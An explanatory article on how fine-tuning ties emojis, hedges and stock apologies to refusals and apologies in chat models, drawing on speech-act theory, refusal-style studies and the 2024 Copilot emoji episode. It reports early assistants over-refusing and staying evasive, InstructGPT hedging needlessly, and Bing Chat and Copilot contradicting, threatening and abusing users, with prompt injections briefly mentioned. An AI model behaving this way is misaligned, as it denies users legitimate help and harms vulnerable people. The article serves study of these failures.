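# How fine-tuning ties emojis, hedges and formatting to apologies and refusals

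## Speech acts, style markers and how training can tie them together

Chat models, which are language models trained to answer people in conversation, often use a particular style for a particular conversational act. For example, chatbots have long refused requests with the words "I'm sorry", and an apology may come with a sad-faced emoji. Some of these habits already exist in the human writing that every language model learns from. Others may come from fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The idea that fine-tuning tied emojis to apologies began as a forum comment on a 2024 failure of Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant.

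Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a train that reaches Leeds before nine on a Tuesday, and the chatbot names one that runs only on Sundays. When the user points out the mistake, the chatbot answers, "I'm sorry, I read the Sunday timetable 😔 The 7:42 gets you there at 8:50." This reply apologizes, withdraws the earlier answer and supplies a new one. It would still do all three without the emoji. The same emoji could also follow a description of a sad film, where it would not be an apology.

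In philosophy and linguistics, a speech act is something a person does by saying something, such as apologizing, refusing, conceding or correcting. A style marker is a countable surface feature of a text, such as an emoji, a hedge like "perhaps", a stock phrase, bold type or a list. A marker is coupled to a speech act when it is more likely, or less likely, to appear in turns that perform the act than in other turns.

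### What makes an utterance an apology or a refusal

The modern theory of speech acts began with the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), he argued that a sentence in the form of a statement does not always report a fact. A person who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes a bet by saying so, and the sentence is neither true nor false. The words are rarely enough on their own. Someone has to take the bet, and a person who names a ship must have been appointed to do so.

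The same words can also be used for different speech acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Philosophers say that the sentence has the same content in all three cases but a different force.

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle says that a person who apologizes expresses regret for having done something, even if he feels none. Since an insincere apology is still an apology, an observer can count a chatbot's reply as one without first deciding whether a language model can regret anything. Searle adds that an apology takes the deed for granted, so someone who apologizes for stepping on your toe is not trying to inform you that he stepped on it.

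Saying "I'm sorry" is not always an apology. Austin held that "I apologize" performs the act, "I repent" only reports a state of mind, and "I am sorry" falls between them. He tested the difference by noting that a person can be sorry, but cannot apologize, without saying anything. Similarly, "I am willing to apologize" makes sense, while "I am willing to be sorry" does not. He concluded that "I am sorry for" sometimes amounts to "I apologize", sometimes describes the speaker's feelings and sometimes does both. He put "I am sorry to have to say" in a separate class of polite phrases that perform no such act.

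Chatbot replies contain all of these uses. "I'm sorry, I read the wrong timetable" apologizes. "I'm sorry about your father's illness" expresses sympathy. It lacks the deed that Searle's account requires, because nobody supposes that the chatbot caused the illness. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" refuses, and its first two words resemble Austin's polite phrase, unless one treats the refusal itself as the deed the speaker regrets. A program that counts every "I'm sorry" as an apology will fail to distinguish the three.

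Early theorists paid much less attention to refusal. Caponetto (2023), in *The pragmatic structure of refusal*, points out that Austin left it off his list of speech acts. On her account, a refusal must be a negative reply to an earlier request, offer or invitation. She separates it from a rebuttal, which contradicts a claim, so people who "refuse to accept" an election result are, in her terms, rebutting a statement. The same distinction applies to chatbot replies. A reply that declines to write a phishing email is a refusal, whereas a reply that tells a user the moon landing did happen rebuts his claim. Searle and Vanderveken (1985), in *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, treat "refuse" as the overt denial of an acceptance, which they distinguish from merely failing to accept, so saying nothing is not a refusal.

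Concession, the act of withdrawing or changing a claim after a challenge, is also independent of apology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker can take back a claim on Wednesday that they made on Monday, but can only apologize for a punch, not take it back. A chatbot can concede without apologizing ("You're right, it's the 7:42") or apologize without conceding ("I apologize for the confusion, but my answer stands").

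Style markers can still help readers recognize speech acts. Austin observed that tone of voice and gestures such as winks, shrugs and frowns help a listener work out the force of an utterance, and that writing reproduces tone poorly. Searle and Vanderveken list punctuation, word order and stress among the ways languages signal force. An emoji in a chat message plausibly serves partly the same purpose as a frown. Pairing a sad face with an apology is therefore not a defect in itself, since it may help the reader see that the writer is apologizing and not just reporting an error.

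### Why people soften refusals

People rarely refuse with a bare "no". The best-known explanation comes from Brown and Levinson (1987), who found striking parallels in how speakers of different languages phrase things and traced them to politeness in their book *Politeness*. Their theory centers on "face", a person's claimed social self-image. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a paper on chatbot refusals, people want others to value their self-image (positive face) and want to act free from imposition (negative face). A refusal threatens both because it rejects what the other person hoped for and blocks what they planned to do.

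Suppose someone asks a colleague for a lift home and the colleague replies, "Sorry, I don't think I can, my car's at the garage." The apology acknowledges the disappointment. The hedge, "I don't think", weakens the statement. *On the Function of Hedging Devices in Negatively Polite Discourse* (Wilamová, 2005) assigns this function to hedges in refusals, disagreements and criticism. The reason puts the blame on the car. The colleague loses a little face by apologizing and explaining, but the two can go on working together.

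Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz turned this kind of observation into a coding scheme in a 1990 chapter that researchers still draw on. A companion paper reports its main findings. Americans typically began a refusal with something positive ("I would like to"), then expressed regret, then gave an excuse. Japanese speakers refusing a social equal tended to skip the positive opening and start with the apology or regret. Japanese speakers also expressed regret more often than Americans did to people of higher status, and less often to people of lower status.

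*The Development of Pragmatic Competence by Japanese Learners of English*, the companion paper by Takahashi and Beebe, also reports counts. Eighty people filled in a questionnaire with twelve written role-plays, such as turning down a worker's request for a raise or a boss's party invitation. Each role-play had a blank that only a refusal would fit, though the instructions never used the word "refusal". Over the twelve refusals, the twenty Americans averaged 3.1 expressions of regret and 9.5 excuses, or roughly one "I'm sorry" or equivalent for every four refusals and a reason in most of them. The twenty Japanese who answered in Japanese averaged 4.4 expressions of regret, including apologies. Japanese keeps apology and regret apart, while English can use "I'm sorry" for both, so the ambiguity that Austin noticed also complicated the coding.

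The two coding schemes treat apologies differently, which affects any later count. Takahashi and Beebe classify a statement of regret as one way of refusing indirectly. Li and colleagues classify an apology as an adjunct, which accompanies a refusal but isn't one itself. Asking how closely "I'm sorry" is tied to refusals only makes sense under this newer scheme, because the older one can count the phrase as part of the refusal.

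A questionnaire of this sort shows what people think they would say, and twenty people are a small sample. There is evidence from ordinary web text about a related act, making requests. For *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) collected requests between users of Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and had five people rate the politeness of each of more than 10,000. Among the Wikipedia requests, 53% of those with an apology ("Sorry to bother you") were in the most polite quarter, compared with 25% of a random sample. Hedged requests scored slightly above average, but only 28% of them reached the top quarter. These findings are not direct evidence about refusals, but they do show that apologetic wording already attaches to particular acts, including some besides refusing, in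 the kind of text that language models learn from.

### From base model to assistant

Developers usually build a chat model in stages. They first train a base model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Given a transcript in which a customer complains, a base model will tend to continue with the sort of apology such transcripts contain, but it has no settled role as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example replies. If the writers of those examples open every refusal with the same sentence, the model will probably learn to use it too. Preference tuning then pushes the model towards replies that are rated higher by people, by a reward model or against written rules. A reward model is a second model that learns from human or AI comparisons how to score replies. This stage can produce habits that nobody specified, because a rating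 usually applies to a whole reply. If well-liked apologies happen to include an emoji, the model can learn to add it to apologies, even if no one asked the raters about emojis.

Some evidence suggests that tuning changes word choice. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, an October 2026 review by Wu, Li and colleagues, describes a 2024 study by Juzek and Ward that identified 21 words that had become more common in scientific abstracts and that GPT-3.5 used more often than human authors did. Comparisons between models suggested that preference training was a plausible contributor, though the exact mechanism remained unclear. The study doesn't show that tuning ties words to particular speech acts, because a word that becomes more common across all abstracts has not become tied to any one of them.

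### The coupling score

To measure a tie, one needs two rates: how often the marker appears in turns that perform the act, and how often it appears in turns that do not. The coupling score compares them as log-odds. Write p for the first rate and q for the second. Then:

coupling score = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Suppose a model uses emojis in 2% of its apologies and 0.2% of its other turns. The odds of an emoji in an apology are 2 to 98, or about 0.0204, with a natural logarithm of −3.89. In other turns, the odds are 2 to 998, or about 0.0020, with a natural logarithm of −6.21. The difference between the logarithms is about 2.3. Exponentiating that difference shows that the odds of an emoji are about ten times as high in an apology as elsewhere.

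A score of zero means no coupling, and a negative score means that the marker is less common in the act than in other turns. For example, emojis in 0.1% of refusals and 0.5% of other turns (again invented figures) would give about −1.6. Log-odds suit rare markers better than subtraction. The gaps between 0.2% and 2% and between 50% and 51.8% are both 1.8 percentage points, but only the first is a strong association.

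Complaints about chatbot style usually leave out the second rate. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring pattern with only a weak link to what the situation calls for, and they argue that raw frequency cannot establish one. Technical prose has to repeat its terms, and reassurance may suit a personal disclosure. A count is informative only when compared with language that has a similar purpose and audience. The human refusal data also lack the second rate. Takahashi and Beebe's questionnaire elicited only refusals, so it gives a rate of regret within refusals but not outside them, and nobody can compute a coupling score from it.

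For a chatbot, the "other turns" have to resemble the apologies in everything except the speech act. If the apologies come from casual chat and the other turns from contract drafting, emojis will look coupled to apologies when they are coupled to casual chat. The turns also have to be similar in length. Wu and colleagues point out that a longer response gives any pattern more chances to appear, so comparing long apologies with short answers will inflate the score.

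Coders also need to label the speech act without relying on the marker. If they identify apologies by looking for "I'm sorry", they will find a near-perfect link between the two only because they defined apologies that way. Li and colleagues avoid this problem for refusals. Their coders first decide whether a reply delivers what the user asked for, regardless of whether it is worded as compliance or refusal, and only then record apologies and hedges.

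Measuring rare markers also requires large samples. With 1,000 apologies and 1,000 other turns, the invented rates above would yield 20 emojis in the apologies and 2 in the other turns, and the usual 95% interval around the score would run from about 0.9 to 3.8. With 50,000 of each, the interval would narrow to roughly 2.1 to 2.5. If the other turns contained no emojis, the formula would give no finite score, so analysts commonly add half a count to each cell.

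### Comparing the score before and after tuning

Human writers already soften refusals and decorate apologies, so a high score in a chat model does not show that tuning created the link. To test that, we need to compare the chat model's score with the base model's. The table again uses invented numbers, for one base model and two chat models that developers might make from it.

| Model | Emojis in apologies | Emojis in other turns | Coupling score |
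|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 0.5% | 0.7 |
| Tuned model A | 2% | 0.2% | 2.3 |
| Tuned model B | 10% | 5.2% | 0.7 |

The base model already has a mild coupling from its training text. In model A, tuning raised the score by 1.6. Model B would seem far more emoji-prone to users, since one apology in ten now contains an emoji, but its score is unchanged because tuning made emojis about ten times as common everywhere. Someone who looked only at apologies would wrongly rank model B as the clearer case of a trained coupling.

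The two rates help explain why the score changed. In model A, emojis became twice as common in apologies, but more than half of the rise in the score, about 0.9 of the 1.6, comes from their becoming rarer in other turns. A developer could produce exactly this pattern by training a model to keep emojis out of ordinary answers, without thinking about apologies at all. The coupling would be real, and tuning would have strengthened it, but it would be misleading to say that the model learned to put emojis in apologies.

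The comparison is harder to run than the table suggests. A base model does not answer questions as an assistant unless the prompt sets up a conversation for it to continue, and the wording of that prompt can shift its style. The two models may also apologize for different things, such as late parcels in one case and arithmetic errors in the other. A fair test gives both models the same situations, ideally in several framings. Where a developer has released a version from each stage, researchers can do the subtraction twice, once across supervised fine-tuning and once across preference tuning, to find out which stage tied the style markers to the speech acts.

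A base model is also an imperfect stand-in for human writing, and a worse one each year. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate by Kobak and colleagues that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. If chatbot prose has spread similarly through the rest of the web, a recent base model will have been trained on many chatbot apologies, and its "before" score will include habits that came from the tuning of earlier models. A base model whose training text ends before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 better shows how people wrote on their own.

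## The apology becomes a fixed formula, 2021 to 2023

Developers have replaced the chat models of 2021 to 2023, and those models' habits are a poor guide to how current assistants talk. But they show how a chatbot's apology first became a fixed formula. One study from the year before ChatGPT's launch also came close to the before-and-after comparison needed to test for coupling.

### Training a chatbot to take criticism

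In *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) tried to improve how chatbots respond when a user tells them they have said something offensive. Dialogue models at the time had learned much of their conversational style from Reddit and responded badly to criticism. One model answered "I think you're a loser" when a user objected to a personal attack.

The three Facebook researchers began with an existing collection of conversations in which people had tried to goad chatbots into offensive remarks. They took 7,049 four-turn extracts, each ending in a remark that crowdworkers had labeled unsafe. New crowdworkers wrote objections, such as "It's sexist to say that women belong in the kitchen." Others then replied as the offender. The researchers told them to be polite and considerate, acknowledge the feedback and not argue, but did not mention apologizing. Of the 11,246 replies, Ung and colleagues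 kept the 7,881 that at least two of three checkers expected to lead to a more civil conversation.

The human replies varied a good deal. "I am sorry" appeared in 9% of them, "Thank you for" in 5%, and "I can see" and "I apologize for" in 3% each.

The main model in the experiment was BST 2.7B, a dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters. Earlier fine-tuning had already taught it friendly small talk, so it was not a base model. Ung and colleagues fine-tuned it further on an equally weighted mix of the new dialogues and ordinary chat, because they expected that the new dialogues alone would make it say "I am sorry" far too often.

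Crowdworkers then sorted the replies to complaints into attacks, evasions, apologies and others. Apologies rose from 19.2% of replies before fine-tuning to about 90% after. The apology category included any reply that was open to the criticism, even if it didn't apologize, so "You're right, thank you for pointing that out" would count. In 83% of comparisons, other raters said the fine-tuned model's reply would lead to a more civil conversation than its predecessor's.

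The fine-tuned model had very few ways of apologizing. Across 788 test dialogues, its five most common replies made up 85% of all its replies (an appendix table gives 82%), and all five were apologies. Before fine-tuning, the model's top five made up 4%. All five apologies begin "I'm sorry, I see it now- thanks for letting me know", and the top two look identical in print because they differ only in minor tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads and writes. The sequence "I'm sorry, I" occurs in only 2% of the human replies, so the model used an uncommon wording in most of its replies rather than simply copying the habits of its training data.

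The repetition came partly from beam search, which Ung and colleagues used to generate replies. Beam search looks for the most probable reply instead of drawing one at random. If twenty apologies are all plausible and one is slightly more probable than the rest, it will pick that one every time. The researchers note that random sampling would give more variety, so the 85% overstates how far the model's underlying probabilities had narrowed. But beam search can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier model used the same settings and repeated itself far less. DialoGPT, a much smaller model, also became repetitive after the same training, with its top five replies making up 60% of the total.

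Many of the stock replies ended with a promise to reflect on the complaint. The model could not keep this promise because it did not learn from the conversation. Ung and colleagues acknowledge that it would go on making the same offensive remarks after apologizing for them.

### Did the apology spread to ordinary conversation?

A model that has learned to apologize after complaints might also start apologizing to people who have not complained. This would be transfer, where a trained habit appears in situations where nobody trained or rewarded it. Ung and colleagues checked for it by counting replies with the word "sorry" in both settings. The last column shows the result of applying the log-odds formula to their percentages.

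| Model | "Sorry" in ordinary chat | "Sorry" after a complaint | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.70% | 15.5% | 1.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 6.09% | 98.4% | 6.9 |

The word came to appear in nearly every reply to a complaint but became hardly more common elsewhere. In ordinary chat, the two percentages represent 48 and 37 replies out of 788, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

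The researchers called their count crude because it mixes two uses of "sorry". "I am sorry I offended you" is apologetic, while "I am sorry this is so difficult" is empathetic. After complaints, most of the fine-tuned model's uses were apologetic, whereas many of the earlier model's were empathetic. In spot checks of ordinary chat, both models' uses were mostly empathetic. The researchers also collected 45 free conversations with the fine-tuned model, each 14 turns long, and every "sorry" in them was empathetic.

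In ordinary chat, the fine-tuned model gave seven replies more than once, and three of them were apologies for causing offense or discomfort. Together the seven made up only 1.9% of its replies. For the smaller DialoGPT, the most common reply to ordinary chat was "I'm sorry, I didn't mean to offend you."

This test was easy to pass because ordinary chat was half of the training. The model had seen thousands of examples of how to reply in the kind of conversation where the researchers then looked for stray apologies. A side experiment reported in a footnote is more revealing. In its original form, the ordinary-chat data gave speakers personas, short descriptions of a character to play, and the safety dialogues had none. To find out whether a model would learn that a missing persona meant an apology was due, Ung and colleagues trained one on that mixture. The model did tie apologies to the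 missing persona, which was an accident of how the researchers had formatted the data. In general conversation, 25% of its replies contained "sorry", and only 40% of those suited the context, so about 15% of all its replies contained a misplaced "sorry".

Even the better model was easy to provoke into needless apologies. In one conversation it mentioned that American women could not vote until 1920. The user replied, "Oh that's so sexist!", meaning the old law, and the model apologized. In another pair of tests, a user described a hairdresser's insult. The model responded normally to "That's an awful thing that she said to you!" but apologized after "That's an awful thing to say to another person!" It seems to have reacted to wording that resembled a complaint, regardless of whom the complaint was about. Ung and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, but in their experience the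 model erred by apologizing too much rather than too little.

The gap of 6.9 compares two situations, so it does not measure coupling. The fine-tuning mainly taught the model when to apologize, and the model used "sorry" because that is how people apologize in English. The narrowing from many human wordings to one is better evidence of a trained style.

### How refusals came to open with an apology

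The assistants released to the public in 2022 and 2023 apologized instead for declining requests. Their developers' papers partly explain how that happened.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that, at an early stage, many of Anthropic's models gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. The researchers thought this happened because helpfulness is harder to learn than refusal. A model could probably score very well on harmful requests with something like "I can't answer that", which only requires it to recognize a harmful request. The ratings made the problem worse because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the data taught the model what to avoid but gave it almost no examples of a good refusal.

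In *Constitutional AI*, a later Anthropic paper, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported that once the earlier assistant had met an objectionable request, it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They blamed crowdworkers' ratings, which had rewarded evasiveness. This is an early report of a refusal style spreading beyond the request that triggered it, though they did not say how often it happened. To fix the problem, they trained a model to explain its objections. In their example, a user asks for help hacking a neighbor's wifi, and the revised reply calls this an invasion of privacy and advises against it without apologizing.

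Hedges may have spread in a similar way. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, sometimes hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. OpenAI's researchers suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. The raters may have favored replies that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. The researchers did not test this explanation.

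ChatGPT's refusals came from a similar process. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that human reviewers rated possible replies using written guidelines for a few broad categories, and that the model generalized from those ratings to users' other requests. The company admitted that ChatGPT sometimes refused when it should not have. The post does not explain why the refusals began with an apology.

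OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the most direct evidence on the wording. During preference tuning, a separate GPT-4 classifier sorted the model's replies using a written rubric, and the results helped determine the reward. The rubric defines a plain refusal as an apology starting with "I", such as "I'm sorry", and a statement of inability, with no reasons given. It lists omitting the opening apology and saying "We apologize" among "undesired format issues". The rubric also prescribes "I'm sorry" as an expression of sympathy. In a separate category for users in emotional distress, the reply must begin with something like "I'm sorry that you're feeling this way."

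GPT-4's plain refusal had to express regret and could not give a reason, which is nearly the opposite of how people refuse. The Americans in Takahashi and Beebe's questionnaire usually gave a reason and only sometimes expressed regret.

The report's examples fit the rubric. One appendix shows how GPT-4 answered nine harmful prompts at launch. It refused eight and opened every refusal with an apology or an expression of sorrow, five times with "My apologies, but". These examples are hand-picked, and the report also includes a refusal to explain bomb-making that has no apology. *ALERT* (2024), a language model safety benchmark by outside researchers, also describes GPT models as giving default replies such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request."

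Still, the examples can't show how much of the habit was new. An early version of GPT-4 mostly complied with the same nine prompts, so it produced few refusals to compare. The base model may also have learned some of the habit from human refusals. Given the rubric, tuning probably strengthened the link between refusing and "I'm sorry". To measure by how much, researchers would need to know how often GPT-4's base model apologized when it did refuse.

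### Tuning as a change of style

By 2023 some researchers suspected that tuning mostly changed a model's style. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning. The examples covered varied topics in a deliberately uniform style. Human judges rated the tuned model's replies as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts.

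Adding 30 conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45.2% to 76.1%. Only 13 of the original examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, but the model gave safe replies to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. It did worse on the ten with malicious intent, replying safely to six. If so few examples can teach a format, a small set of refusals that all start with the same words could plausibly teach a model to open its refusals that way. The opening does not have to be an apology. When one user asked how to break up a colleague's relationship, the model replied that trying to do so would be unethical, without saying sorry.

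Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the change token by token. Their method has three steps:

1. The tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the question and the answer so far, and ranks every possible next token.
3. The researchers look up where the tuned model's choice falls in that ranking. They call the position unshifted if it comes first, marginal if it comes second or third, and shifted if it comes lower.

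Across 1,000 questions answered by the chat version of Meta's Llama 2, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. In a comparison of three pairs of base and tuned models, 5% to 7% of positions were shifted. Facts mostly fell in unshifted positions. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the base model would also have chosen "Chihuahua". The shifted tokens included greetings and pleasantries ("Hello", "Thank"), connecting words ("However", "Instead") and words used in refusals ("cannot", "sorry" and "apolog", the start of "apologize"). Shifts were largest near the start of a reply and shrank as it went on. Later studies also found this concentration inside the models.

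Two of the three tuned models had only supervised fine-tuning, yet "However" and "cannot" were among the tokens that shifted in all three pairs, so this kind of change does not require preference tuning. Lin and colleagues also note that developers often take supervised examples from proprietary models such as GPT-4, which would let one company's stock phrases pass into another company's model.

A small share of shifted tokens can change a whole reply. In a 60-token answer, 5% is three tokens. If one of them is "sorry" at the very start, the base model may then give "but I cannot" a high probability, and the method will count those words as unshifted. The tuned model has refused where the base model might have complied, yet only a few tokens count as shifted. The percentages measure how often the two models' predictions differ after the same preceding words, but not how much their answers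 would differ if each model wrote its own.

Later work supports the finding about style but questions the larger hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), 100 examples were enough to improve a model's style and formatting on mathematics and multi-step questions. Its answers could look right at a glance and still be wrong, and its reasoning kept improving as the researchers added examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that earlier studies showed that superficial methods work to some degree but did not measure how much of tuning is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" were too vague to settle the dispute, and that supporters had relied on different kinds of evidence.

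*Nudging* (2024) ran a similar token comparison on other model pairs, including a much larger Llama 2, and found that base and tuned models disagreed more where the base model was uncertain. That fits the shifts at the start of replies, since an answer can reasonably begin in many ways and tuning can settle on one. It also suggests that tuning often selects from styles the base model already has. Lin and colleagues had direct evidence of this, because strong base models given three example answers and some general instructions in the prompt matched or surpassed some tuned models without any tuning.

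None of these results shows that tuning tied a marker to a particular speech act. Lin and colleagues pooled the tokens from all kinds of replies, so a shifted "sorry" could mean that the tuned model refuses more often, that it uses "sorry" in a larger share of its refusals, or that it expresses more sympathy. Only the second would clearly tie "sorry" more closely to refusing. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to label each reply by speech act and compare how often "sorry" appears within each group.

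The method can also hardly detect rare markers such as emojis, because it examines only the tuned model's most probable token at each step. If tuning raised the chance of a sad face at the end of an apology from 0.2% to 2%, the emoji would still never be the most probable token, so it would not appear in any of the answers the researchers compared.

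## Copilot's emoji failure and the explanations offered, 2023 to 2024

Bing Chat, the search assistant that Microsoft launched in February 2023 and later renamed Copilot, often used emojis. A year after the launch, users found that asking it to avoid them could make it apologize repeatedly, with more emojis, and sometimes make threats. This failure prompted the forum comment that blamed fine-tuning for tying emojis to apologies. Outsiders could not examine the model, so the evidence consists of screenshots, press reports and one reporter's trials.

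### Emojis in Bing Chat

Willison's blog post *Bing* (2023) reproduces several early conversations with the chatbot. In one, a user asks where *Avatar: The Way of Water* is showing, and the chatbot insists that the year is 2022 and the film is not out yet. It later calls the user "unreasonable and stubborn" and finally demands an apology or a better attitude.

Willison quotes ten of the chatbot's replies, and eight of them contain a smiling face 😊. Seven of those eight open with "I'm sorry, but", yet none of the seven is an apology. Most contradict the user ("I'm sorry, but I'm not wrong"), and one turns down an offer of guidance. The only apology among the ten, "I apologize for the confusion", has no emoji. In this conversation, the smiling face tended to appear when the chatbot contradicted the user. A program that counted every "I'm sorry" as an apology would have wrongly linked the emoji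 to apologizing. Ten replies are far too few for a coupling score, especially since Willison chose the conversation for its strangeness.

The opening words resemble those that OpenAI's GPT-4 rubric prescribed for refusals. Bing Chat ran on a version of GPT-4, but outsiders do not know whether Microsoft's version had gone through the same training.

Other conversations on Willison's page contain different pairings. In one, the chatbot put a smiling face after threatening to report a student to the authorities for hacking. When another user pointed out that it could not retrieve an earlier conversation, it wrote "I'm sorry, there is no conversation there" and added a sad face. That pairing is close to the one the forum commenter later described. But the chatbot later put sad faces after statements that were not apologies, about being scared and losing its memories. Daring Fireball's *Bing,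 the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023) describes the chatbot as seeming to use emojis much as many people do.

It is unclear where the emojis came from. Users extracted what appeared to be the chatbot's system prompt, the instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The version Willison reproduces includes a rule about bold type but none about emojis. The closest instruction is to give responses that are "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", which Willison thought might explain much of the odd behavior. He also suspected that Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead of training on human ratings, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT. Users disagreed about whether the leaked text was complete. If it was, the model must have picked up its emojis from its original training text or from tuning.

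Microsoft soon commented on the chatbot's tone, though not on its emojis. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* (2023) reports that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive, and that it sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. The company limited the length of conversations for a time and also let users choose a style of reply. It described "Precise" replies as shorter and focused on search, "Creative" replies as longer and more descriptive, and "Balanced" replies as in between.

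### A request to avoid emojis

In February 2024 a Reddit user posted a conversation with Copilot. The user had claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and asked Copilot not to use emojis, saying they would cause "extreme pain". *Chatbots keep going rogue* (Davalos and Bass, 2024), a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried, reports that Copilot used an emoji anyway and then wrote, "Oops, I'm sorry I accidentally used an emoji". It did the same thing three more times, and eventually told the user that it did not care whether they lived or died.

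Other people tried the request and posted their results. Jacob Roach, a reporter who had assumed the screenshots were fake, got similar replies when he tried it for Digital Trends' *‘Take this as a threat’ — Copilot is getting unhinged again*. In one of his conversations, Copilot first agreed to avoid emojis. It soon called what it had written a joke, wrote that it hoped he was hurt by it and told him to take it as a threat. The reply ended with a devil emoji. In another conversation, it produced a long series of sentences with the same pattern, such as "I'm your enemy. I'm your tormentor." Reddit users posted replies in which Copilot called itself the most evil AI in the world or declared its love.

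Microsoft investigated and told Bloomberg that users had tried to fool Copilot with prompt injections, which are inputs written to get around a developer's instructions. A spokesperson said that only a small number of prompts had this effect and that people using the service as intended would not see it. The company said it had strengthened its safety filters to detect and block such prompts.

Microsoft's description fits many of the later conversations, since Roach admits that he and many of the Reddit users were trying to break Copilot. It fits the original request less well, because asking a chatbot to leave out emojis does not, on its face, bypass any safety system, and a sincere user could ask for the same thing. It is unknown whether this user was sincere, because they did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

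Davalos and Bass also interviewed the data scientist Colin Fraser, who denied using any trickery in his own, separate conversation with Copilot. He had asked whether he should "end it all", and Copilot first encouraged him to live, then suggested that he might have nothing to live for and closed with a devil emoji. His case suggests that Copilot could turn hostile without an elaborate prompt, but it does not show whether the person who asked for no emojis was sincere. Microsoft's statement does not explain why an emoji would have started the trouble.

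### A reporter's trials

Roach's attempts are the closest thing to an experiment on the failure. He tried several versions of the request, making 20 or more attempts in Creative mode, which he describes as more informal and full of emojis. Copilot sometimes ended its first paragraph with an emoji, and every time it did, the conversation got worse. When it answered without one, it ended the conversation and asked him to start a new topic.

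These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the first emoji caused the rest, because Copilot closed the conversations that had no emoji, so those conversations could not go wrong later. Roach also does not report how many of his attempts contained a slip, so readers cannot work out from his article how often the request failed.

Roach then asked Copilot to answer only in exclamation points or to avoid commas, and it did "surprisingly well". So its trouble with emojis was probably not a general inability to follow rules about what to leave out. The problem also can't simply be that common habits are hard to suppress, because commas are far more common than emojis in almost any prose. However, Roach does not say whether he gave a medical reason for the punctuation rules. If he didn't, he changed both the restriction and the reason given for it.

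The medical reason seems to have affected Copilot's replies. When Roach replaced it with a milder statement that emojis caused him "great distress", Copilot still used them but became more apologetic. He guessed that serious topics such as PTSD and seizures triggered the more disturbing replies. A fair test would pair each kind of request with each kind of reason, including an ordinary one, such as a screen reader that reads every emoji aloud.

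Copilot's system prompt could also have affected the results. Nobody has shown what instructions Creative mode contained in February 2024. If they encouraged a playful style with emojis, Copilot had conflicting instructions and could have failed even without a link between emojis and apologies.

The conversations on Reddit are also a biased sample, because people post a chatbot's threats but rarely post the times it does as they ask. Roach's trials avoid some of this bias, but they cover only Creative mode. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023) reported that Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin put Creative at about 15% of use, compared with 60% to 70% for Balanced. Microsoft removed the Creative option in August 2024, so nobody outside the company can repeat the trials on the same system.

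### Four explanations

The commenter who blamed fine-tuning thought the model tended to use emojis, especially in apologies, and so produced one from time to time whatever the user had asked. This would explain why Roach's more apologetic conversation still had emojis. It explains the first slip less well, since that emoji ended a paragraph agreeing to the request. The paragraph may also have expressed sympathy for the user's condition, which is different from apologizing. The devil emojis ended threats, and most of the smiling faces in Willison's *Avatar* conversation ended contradictions. A model that ended most of its paragraphs with an emoji, whatever they were about, would have behaved similarly.

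The comment was a reply to someone who wondered instead whether a separate component was adding the emojis, perhaps a second model that checked whether each reply was apologetic and, if so, attached exactly one emoji. The emoji would then appear in the main model's reply, and the model would have to account for it. Someone else compared this to split-brain patients, who invent reasons for actions that the other half of the brain began. Another commenter had noticed a short delay before the emojis appeared.

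Parts of this are plausible. Copilot apparently did have safeguards that could end a conversation early, as they did in Roach's trials. Similar safeguards may have produced the reply quoted in The Star's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* (2023), "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation." A model can also react to text it did not generate. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers placed off-topic text in a model's reply, and that text alone was enough to make the model stop and start again. An emoji inserted by another program might therefore also prompt an apology.

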